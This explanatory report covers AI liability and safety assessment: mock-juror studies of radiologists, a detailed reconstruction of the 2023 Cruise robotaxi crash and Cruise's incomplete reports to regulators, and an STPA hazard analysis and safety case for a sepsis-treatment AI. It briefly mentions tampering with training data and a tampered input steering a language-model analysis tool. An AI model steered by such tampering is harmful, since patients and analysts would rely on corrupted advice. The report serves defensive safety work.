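| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

How a hospital uses the software also affects whether jurors blame the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% ruled against a radiologist who had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

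All these participants read a short story. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case, and either could weaken the effect.

### The pull towards agreement

Courts mostly see the disagreements between doctors and AI systems in which the doctor was wrong. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them show a bleed. A radiologist who overrules every flag is right 95 times and may face five lawsuits. One who orders another test for all 100 patients avoids the lawsuits, but 95 patients get a test they didn't need.

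Doctors call this defensive medicine. It happens because a radiologist who orders another scan pays almost nothing for it, whereas the care model assumes that whoever chooses a precaution also pays for it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone who pays for healthcare bears the expense.

It is less clear how much this affects doctors' use of AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about the opposite danger, that relying on AI without thinking could amount to negligence. In a British hospital study, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays, but they soon became comfortable overriding it.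 Mock jurors' opinions may therefore influence doctors less than the experiments suggest, perhaps because few doctors know about them.

Pressure to agree with an AI system is not always harmful. Skin doctors often ignored good advice from CORA, an accurate system. With a system like that, fear of a lawsuit might improve the average diagnosis by making doctors follow its advice more often, but it could also lead them to accept more of its rare dangerous mistakes.

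Developers respond to liability too. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high. High liability leads the developer to make the system more accurate, which encourages doctors to rely on it. The model shows that this can happen, but does not measure how often.

### Does liability make people safer?

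Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births between 1989 and 2001, when many states changed their malpractice laws. Complications of labour became more common where states capped damages for pain and suffering, and less common where states stopped patients from collecting one defendant's share of the damages from another. The second reform made doctors more likely to pay for their own mistakes, so both results fit the care model.

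Active-duty patients in American military hospitals cannot sue over negligent treatment. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in a 2019 study that this immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that doctors provide under threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to be wasted.

The two studies are compatible, because liability can prevent careless mistakes and still lead to unnecessary tests. The balance between preventing mistakes and causing unnecessary precautions is likely to be better for an AI developer than for a doctor, because the developer pays for its own precautions and can fix a fault in every copy of the system at once. That is an argument for placing more of the loss on developers, but nobody has yet measured how doing so affects accidents involving AI.

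Fear of liability can also lead people to hide information. Three of the ten physicians in the interview study worried about how AI would change the ways they protect themselves legally. One was concerned about having to record whether they had accepted or rejected its advice. A hospital needs these records to find out which recommendations its doctors distrust, but a patient's lawyer could use them against a doctor.

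Ryan and colleagues favour a "just culture", in which people can report incidents and concerns without fear of blame. Aviation has had a version of this since 1976. Pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, and the American aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an accidental violation. Hospitals could protect reports about AI in a similar way and still compensate patients who come to harm.

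Lawsuits can also bring out information. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on old malpractice claims. It found many injuries from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. Monitoring equipment was already spreading quickly, so it is hard to say how many lives the study saved. The insurers had those files because they had covered the claims, and insurers that exclude AI from their policies will have far fewer files to study.

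## One accident assessed both ways: the Cruise robotaxi collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise paid for two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Cruise filed both reports with a state regulator, with parts of Exponent's report redacted (Cruise, 2024).

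Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety processes as a whole. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines and recommends assuming that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

### Seventeen seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 pm the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her in front of the robotaxi and drove off.

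| Seconds before (−) or after impact with the robotaxi | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer away | 19.1 mph |
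| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel-slip readings make the software end the manoeuvre | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

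### The car's mistakes

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Under the vehicle standards, the problem was inadequate design, which ISO 21448 covers, not a malfunction.

The first weakness was in prediction. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When she stopped in the next lane, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility, so the car kept going at about the same speed even after the Nissan hit her.

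The software then lost track of her. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, it was identifying her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, but the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

Exponent's summary says the collision may not have been avoidable, and Cruise went further, announcing that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. But Koopman cites a later page of Exponent's report, which says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

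A rough calculation suggests that this was possible, but only just. At 18.4 mph a car covers 27 feet per second. If the woman was lying still, stopping within 21.5 feet required a deceleration of

27² ÷ (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 feet per second squared

or about 0.53 g, which is fairly hard braking. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have needed about 0.85 g, close to the limit on a dry road. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

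The robotaxi had a much better chance of avoiding the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before impact, when the Nissan hit her in view of the robotaxi's cameras. The robotaxi was then roughly 75 feet from where it would hit her, and at 17.6 mph it could have stopped in less than half that distance. In its summary, Exponent doubts that reacting to the Nissan's collision would have been enough, but the published version omits at least part of the calculation. Based on the published speeds, software that braked for a collision in the next lane would probably have prevented the second impact.

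The dragging had two further causes. The software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the positions of objects it had tracked just before impact. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid all but a raised leg from its lidar (laser-based) sensors, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision.

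The car was already in that lane, so it should still have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a stopping place. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them. It ended the manoeuvre only because her body made a wheel slip, which it treated as a problem with the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

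In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that its new software would have kept the car still after the collision. The recall notice described the defect as a wrong response after a crash and did not mention the failure to anticipate the first impact.

### Why nobody stopped the car

An assessor who includes the organisation would also ask why Cruise let a car move after hitting someone without first checking with a person. Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

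Koopman suggests that earlier criticism may have influenced this design. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco, and the fire department had complained for months about robotaxis getting in its way. The city had asked the state to set safety requirements before allowing the companies to expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The state approved the expansion anyway, and a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. No published document shows that these complaints led to the decision to pull over automatically, but if they did, a measure meant to keep the road clear for emergency crews made this woman's injuries worse.

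Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The Uber crash showed that a safety driver may not be watching the road, but even a distracted one would probably have felt the car run over someone and kept it from moving again.

Information also moved slowly within the company. One remote operator reported seeing the woman on the car's bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the remote team classed the crash as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise told him to bring his phone in and not to upload the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. An engineer worked out from the car's data that the car had dragged her, and at 3:45 am he posted this in an online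 channel that 77 employees were using.

Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people passed through an online "war room" with nobody clearly in charge. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and senior managers concentrated on correcting them. Press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after learning about the dragging.

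On 3 October engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. The collision was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and Vogt called it an "edge case". An overall safety record is weak evidence of how a car will behave the next time someone is underneath it. The cars stayed in service for another three weeks with the same fault.

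### What Cruise told the authorities

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions. Notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". Nobody raised it in the meeting, and the video kept failing because the engineer showing it had a poor internet connection at home.

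NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. But its *Consent Order* records that Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October left out the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal had drafted the first report for a senior lawyer's approval and filed the second without legal review.

There are conflicting accounts of the meeting between Cruise and California's DMV. The department's suspension order (California DMV, 2023) says the video ended when the car first stopped and that officials learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the whole video, and that connection problems may have hidden the end. San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials saw the video without interruptions later that day and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

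The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. Two concern the danger the cars posed, and two concern what Cruise had misrepresented or failed to disclose.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, though it also found that some employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The first finding now looks too generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Luu, who summarised Quinn Emanuel's report, argues that the conduct it criticises is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most.

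### Fines, a settlement and the end of the service

Cruise's fines were small, about $2.1 million in total, and all of them were for what the company had reported or failed to report, not for hitting or dragging the woman. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle claims that it had withheld information; the state later set the penalty at $112,500. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle the criminal case.

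Cruise also settled with her, for $8 million to $12 million according to press reports, so no court decided how to divide responsibility between the company and the Nissan's driver.

Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing the authorities left, and in December 2023 the company cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the accident may have hastened the end of the service without being the main cause.

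### The two assessments compared

| Question | Technical assessment | Socio-technical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her? | It did not anticipate the collision in the next lane and then lost track of her | Cruise had removed the safety driver, who might have slowed down |
| Why did it drag her? | It misjudged the point of impact and had a faulty map | The design let it move without a remote operator's approval |
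| Why did the fault stay on the road? | Outside its scope | Managers kept the fleet running, and the DMV did not know about the dragging |
| What was the remedy? | New software that keeps the car still after such a crash | A smaller crisis team, senior approval of crash reports and closer federal oversight |

Before it would consider lifting the suspension, the DMV required Cruise both to show that it had tested its technical changes and to explain why it had not shared complete data at first. The federal order added two years of regular reports on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.

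A better model could have prevented the dragging and probably the robotaxi's first impact too, though no software improvement would have stopped the Nissan from hitting the woman. Cruise would then have had no dragging to conceal, and the DMV would have had much less reason to suspend it. This is a strong argument for putting technical work first, because even complete honesty on 3 October could not have undone the woman's injuries.

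Better software would not have fixed Cruise's reporting either. NHTSA says the company amended reports on four other crashes to add missing details, so the problem went beyond this collision. After a later crash, the same managers would probably have had to decide, with equally poor information, whether to ground the fleet.

Cruise could have prevented the dragging without improving the car's perception. The software had already detected a collision, and Cruise had designed it to treat anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A rule that the car must then wait for a remote operator would have kept it still. That rule would have been fairly easy to write, but Cruise would have had to accept its cars blocking lanes more often.

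The rule looks obvious now that everyone knows the woman was under the car. Before the accident, a designer could reasonably have worried more about leaving a damaged car in traffic, and only records of many collisions could show which choice usually does less harm. The Cruise case is also unusually well documented, because the company handled the aftermath so badly that investigators wrote a long report about it. A company that reports a crash promptly and fully leaves outsiders much less to study, so this case cannot show how often organisational failures make accidents worse.

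Security played little part, since nobody attacked the car or its remote link. It would matter more under the waiting rule, because an attacker could jam the link and leave a car stuck in the road after a minor collision, or impersonate the operator and order the car to drive on.

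## Carrying out a combined assessment: hazard analysis and safety case

Investigators of the Cruise collision knew which accident to explain, but a hospital planning to use a new AI system has to identify possible accidents in advance and decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Engineers use a hazard analysis to find the possible accidents and a safety case to justify the safeguards.

The AI Clinician, one of Burton and colleagues' case studies, is simple enough to take through both stages. Researchers at Imperial College London built it to advise intensive-care doctors on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure, doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid also harms them,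 and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the hospital death rate from septic shock, the most severe form, as more than 40%. Doctors still disagree about the best balance between the two treatments.

The developers trained the AI Clinician on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, dividing each stay into four-hour blocks (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). For each block, the system uses 48 measurements to place the patient in one of 750 groups, then recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors. In training, a series of decisions scored well if the patient was alive 90 days after admission. A doctor decides whether to follow the advice. The developers describe this version as a proof of concept, so this example assumes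 that a British hospital is considering a finished one.

### A hazard analysis in four steps

Leveson's hazard analysis method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts look for instructions that would be dangerous even if every part worked. They define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the unsafe control actions and work out what could cause each one.

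The hospital's losses would include a patient's death or organ damage. They might also include another patient going without an intensive-care bed, because the AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor than doctors gave, and in Britain patients on these drugs need a high-dependency or intensive-care bed. A third loss is harm that nobody can explain to the family or compensate them for.

For the AI Clinician, the analysts might list five hazards:

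- A patient with dangerously low blood pressure gets too little treatment.
- A patient gets more vasopressor than the circulation can tolerate.
- A patient gets more fluid than the body can handle.
- The vasopressor dose changes abruptly.
- Nobody can establish who chose a dose, or why.

The analysts then turn each hazard into a safety constraint. For abrupt changes, the constraint might be that the dose must not jump from one block to the next unless a doctor has confirmed the reason.

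Next they draw the control diagram, with the regulator at the top and the patient at the bottom. Down arrows show instructions and up arrows show feedback. The same information fits in a table.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves the system or withdraws approval | Trial results, incident reports |
| Developer | Trains and updates the model, writes the instructions | Performance data and complaints from hospitals |
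| Hospital | Chooses the wards, trains staff, sets staffing levels | Audits, incident reports |
| Doctor | Orders doses, accepts or rejects advice | Examination, bedside monitor, patient record, nurse |
| AI Clinician | Recommends doses | Electronic patient record only |
| Nurse | Sets the pumps | Patient, bedside monitor, doctor's orders |

The AI Clinician only gives advice, but the analysts include it as a controller because a busy doctor may do whatever it recommends. The table already shows one weakness, which is that nobody can record the fluid patients lose through their skin and breath. Burton and colleagues point out that the system might therefore recommend more fluid even when any doctor could see that the patient already had too much.

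Every controller acts on a process model, the engineering term for its current picture of the situation, and this model can be wrong. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a Mars lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, triggering the touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines when, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

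In the third step, the analysts examine each control action using the four cases in *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*. They consider what would happen if the controller failed to give the action, gave it when doing so was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

| Way of being unsafe | AI Clinician's vasopressor advice | Doctor's response |
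|---|---|---|
| Not given | Recommends no drug when blood pressure is dangerously low | Does not reject dangerous advice |
| Given when unsafe | Recommends the highest dose when blood pressure is already high | Rejects good advice and orders a dangerous dose |
| Wrong time | Bases its advice on readings from before the patient got worse | Rejects the advice after the nurse has set the pump |
| Wrong duration | Keeps recommending a high dose after the patient recovers | Leaves a temporary dose running overnight |

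The analysts examine the regulator, developer and hospital in the same way. A developer's update can be unsafe if staff still have the instructions for the old version, and a regulator's approval can be unsafe if it covers patients unlike those in the evidence.

### What could cause one dangerous dose

The fourth step is the hardest for beginners, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure partly because they may get stuck there. In one unsafe action from the table, the AI Clinician recommends the highest vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and the doctor accepts it.

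The cause may be ordinary hospital work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how nurses give infusions in intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. Until then, the electronic record is out of date, and the AI Clinician might treat the patient as having had no vasopressor, although nobody has acted unreasonably.

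An attacker could also be responsible. False readings in the patient record would disagree with the bedside monitor, so a doctor who checked the monitor could catch them. Tampering with the training data would be harder to spot, because the patient's readings would all be genuine and only the advice would be wrong. A threat analysis like the one car makers use would rate how difficult each attack is.

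Doctors who over-rely on the system may act on bad advice, whatever caused it. Burton and colleagues note that if doctors form their own opinion every time, the system saves them little effort, but if they accept its advice without doing so, the system is no longer advisory.

Unclear accountability makes this worse. The AI Clinician recommends a range of doses, and Burton and colleagues assume that the bedside nurse would choose the exact dose with advice from doctors. A doctor who accepts the highest range may expect the nurse to start at its lowest dose, while the nurse may think the doctor has approved its highest. If the patient has a stroke, the hospital can point to the regulator's approval and the developer can point to the doctor's final decision, so the doctor is likely to become the "liability sink".

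This analysis is useful only if someone is required to address each cause. The hospital might require nurses to record emergency doses before anyone asks for new advice, and doctors to order an exact dose. It could also insert dangerous recommendations into training exercises and count how many the doctors catch. The developer would have to protect its training data and check it for tampering.

### The BIG argument

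The hazard analysis produces a list of constraints. The safety case must then show that the hospital has met them and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Habli and colleagues offer a template for the safety case called the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has an ethics argument at the top, supported by a system argument, which is supported by an argument about the model.

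The ethics argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Its main claim is that the system distributes benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fairly among everyone it affects. A hospital system that improved average survival would not meet this standard if one group of patients bore the risk and gained nothing.

The system argument covers the ward. Its claim is that the system is safe enough throughout its working life, within its intended conditions and outside them. It includes the hazards and constraints from the STPA, the doctor's checks and the hospital's staffing.

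The model argument has a narrower claim, that the model meets the safety requirements set in the system argument. The evidence covers six stages, from defining the model's role and choosing its data to testing and deployment. A general-purpose model needs a different version of this argument, organised around its dangerous capabilities. The AI Clinician would need that version only if it included a general-purpose model, such as a language model added to explain its recommendations. Safety cases for general-purpose models are still at an early stage, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them "nascent".

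Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between the arguments with a different sepsis model. An abrupt change in vasopressor dose can harm a patient, and the developers found that the model recommended one in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the doctors who had treated the same patients. The developers then gave the model information about the size of each dose change and penalised large changes during training. The share fell to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. The developers had used a clinical hazard to change the model's training objective, and clinicians could see from the new rate how much of the hazard remained.

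The same hazard can arise with the AI Clinician. It bases its recommendations only on the patient's present state, so unlike a doctor it has no built-in tendency to continue the previous treatment.

The arguments also depend on each other in less obvious ways. A claim about autonomy in the ethics argument can also affect the system argument because, as Habli and colleagues note, people who cannot freely disagree with a system are a weak safeguard against its mistakes. If junior doctors have to justify every rejection to a manager, the system argument loses some of its support.

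### Testing the AI Clinician's advice

Testing the AI Clinician by giving patients whatever it recommends would be unsafe, so its developers have compared its advice with the treatment that past patients received. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked clinical experts to define four dangerous treatments, then counted how often human doctors had given them.

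| Dangerous treatment | How often doctors gave it to patients at risk | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | 53.7% | No agreed threshold for low blood pressure |
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% | Some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high pressure |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% | Venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid |
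| Highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% | The same problem of measuring fluid |

The original AI Clinician recommended three of these treatments less often than doctors had given them, and the difference for the third in the table was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for each of the four. Doctors had given one of the dangerous treatments in about 2.2% of all recorded decisions, and the retrained model recommended one of them in 1.9%.

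Part of the hospital's safety case could use these figures alongside an experiment with doctors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients. For two of them, the researchers had written dangerous advice and presented it as the output of an AI system.

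| Argument | Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients share the benefits and risks of the advice fairly | None yet from patients treated on its advice | Boston records from 2001 to 2012 may not represent this hospital's patients |
| System | Doctors stop dangerous advice before it reaches a patient | Doctors said they would stop 83% of dangerous recommendations, or 92% counting those who asked for a senior opinion | The doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients |
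| Model | The retrained model recommends the four dangerous treatments less often than doctors give them | 1.9% of decisions, compared with 2.2% | Some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions were probably right |

An assessor can use these figures to estimate how many dangerous recommendations would get past the doctors. In 1,000 decisions the model would give about 19 dangerous recommendations. If doctors stop 83% of them, about three get through. If doctors come to trust the system and stop only 40%, about 11 get through. A hospital that promised no more than five per 1,000 would then have broken its promise, even though the model has not changed. The calculation is only illustrative, because it combines a real model with invented advice. It also leaves out the harm doctors may do when they reject good advice. In the simulation they said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

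The doubt about the model is more serious than the small difference between 1.9% and 2.2% might suggest. Nearly three quarters of the doctors' dangerous decisions involved leaving low blood pressure untreated. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but acknowledge that some dying patients will have remained in the data. Doctors may have left those patients' blood pressure low on purpose, so the comparison is least reliable for the decisions that contribute most to it. The researchers also tested the retrained model on its training data, which could make it look better than it would with new patients.

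The figures for doctors may not apply to complex cases either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its advice was better than the original treatment overall but significantly worse in complex cases. When 228 American physicians used it for six complex decisions, those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. Physicians can evidently correct poor advice, but they still missed the best treatment in more than 40% of these decisions.

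The lack of evidence from real patients is the best reason to refuse routine use. Festor and colleagues cite a trial, published by Perry Wilson and colleagues in 2021, in which an alert for kidney injury showed possible harm in some settings. The trial found no overall effect on patients, but in its two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it. A test of the alert's accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Nobody has fully explained it, and it could partly be chance because there were only two such hospitals.

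A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds decision support for sepsis acceptable at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before a system treats patients unsupervised. Given the evidence in the fragment, it would be reasonable to run a closely monitored trial of the AI Clinician but not to use it on every ward.

Someone must still decide whether three dangerous doses in 1,000 decisions are too many. Burton and colleagues suggest using reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Doctors, engineers, lawyers and others affected would judge particular cases, compare their judgments with general principles, and revise either until the two are consistent. They might agree in principle that a doctor always has the final word, then reconsider when they discuss a night shift with one doctor for 20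 patients. They could conclude that the hospital should not use the system at night. Burton and colleagues also want the safety case to state how the developer, the hospital and the user divide moral and legal responsibility, which would settle the confusion over who picks the exact dose.

### A number for the human side

Many engineers would like to include people and organisations in the risk calculation itself. A standard way to write risk is as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a set of consequences:

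R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here s is an accident scenario, f is how likely it is and c is the harm it could do. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed standards and research on risk and found no equation with an explicit term for how well the machine, its operators and the organisation work together. They propose adding one, which they call socio-technical alignment (STA):

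R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, lower values reduce it, and higher values, up to a maximum of 2, increase it. STA depends on how transparent the AI system is, how competent its operators are and how much they trust it, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

Their example is a port where ships take on liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. The designers add a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. An ordinary calculation shows the risk falling, because the AI system misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the risk could rise if the operators don't understand the monitor, or don't know what to do when it contradicts the AI system.

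Flehmig and colleagues are right about the danger, but nobody can yet measure STA. Their paper does not give a scale for STA's three parts or a rule for combining them, and they acknowledge that their case study does not validate the variable. The multiplication sign in their equation stands for "interaction", so the equation does not specify whether STA changes the likelihood of an accident, its consequences or both.

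The upper limit of 2 is also hard to defend. In the hospital example, if the doctors' catch rate falls from 83% to 40%, three and a half times as many dangerous recommendations get through. STA could not represent an increase that large, although it could represent an improvement of any size. If an analyst has already included the doctors' catch rate in the likelihood of each scenario, multiplying by STA counts its effect twice.

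A simpler solution is to give human behaviour its own branch in the calculation, as in the estimate of three dangerous doses per 1,000 decisions. The hospital can measure the catch rate directly and repeat the measurement every few months. Safety culture is harder to fit into a branch, but the three parts of STA make a reasonable checklist for it, as long as nobody converts the answers into a number that looks more precise than it is.

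### Rules that already ask for parts of this

No rule requires the whole assessment, but several require large parts of it.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, written mainly for driverless vehicles | A safety case that covers the whole life of the product, with independent assessment |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary American guidance from 2023 | Clear responsibilities, a description of the context, and ways to measure and manage risks |
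| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law for high-risk systems | Risk management throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems | Human oversight by people who can override the system and are aware of automation bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and security, including protection against corrupted training data |
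| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Required for health software in the English NHS | Clinical safety cases from the manufacturer and from the organisation that uses the software |

UL 4600 comes closest to a combined assessment. It calls for the manufacturer to consider security, maintenance and safety culture as well as the vehicle's design, and to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road. Because it sets no fixed pass mark, its value depends heavily on the independent assessor.

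The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI risks as socio-technical in its framework, which has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company can adopt as much of the framework as it likes, and nobody checks the result unless a customer or a law requires a check.

The AI Act's articles are binding but do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws. A system like the AI Clinician would most likely count as a medical device and fall under the later date. Once the rules apply, a hospital that uses a high-risk system will also have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

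The two NHS standards matter most to the imagined British hospital because they are in force now and give it duties of its own. The developer's safety case cannot show that this ward has enough doctors to check the advice.

None of these rules requires anyone to set out in advance who would compensate an injured patient, so a company could comply with all of them and leave that question to the courts.

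### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Before STPA, engineers had several ways to find hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part could fail. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An FMEA of the AI Clinician would probably find a broken connection to the patient record. It might miss an abrupt dose change that the model recommends while working as its developers intended, though a good analyst could add this as a failure of the model's function.

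A presentation from the systems engineering society INCOSE similarly assigns FMEA to parts that are unreliable but not dangerous, and STPA to dangerous situations in which everything is reliable. Several methods, including STPA and fault trees, cover cases that are both unreliable and dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas claim much more for STPA. They report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, along with many others, often involving software. In some cases the analysts were studying a system that had already had an accident they didn't know about, and only STPA identified its cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and money.

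The two are STPA's inventor and one of its leading teachers, so independent results carry more weight. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system in 2019 and concluded that the methods gave similar results. One comparison cannot refute the larger claim, but it shows that STPA's advantage is not guaranteed. The difference probably depends largely on the system. A collision-avoidance system has a narrow job, whereas the AI Clinician has a nurse, a doctor and an incomplete patient record between its advice and the patient.

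The number of scenarios an analysis finds is also an imperfect measure of its success. One analyst may record "the doctor accepts bad advice" as a single scenario and another may divide it into ten. A hospital can run out of time to deal with either list. Comparing the lists with later incidents would be more informative.

### Cost, disagreement and paper exercises

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and describes the effort it takes, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use. The paper proposes having a language model do part of the work. It then applies STPA to that arrangement and finds new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with unresolved errors. A hospital that used such a tool would need someone who could do the analysis without it.

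The expense is easier to justify for a system that can kill a patient than for one that schedules appointments. Habli and colleagues likewise say that the argument and evidence should become more detailed as a system becomes more critical, novel and uncertain. A short STPA of one dangerous dose, like the one above, might take a small team a few days and could still reveal the confusion between doctor and nurse.

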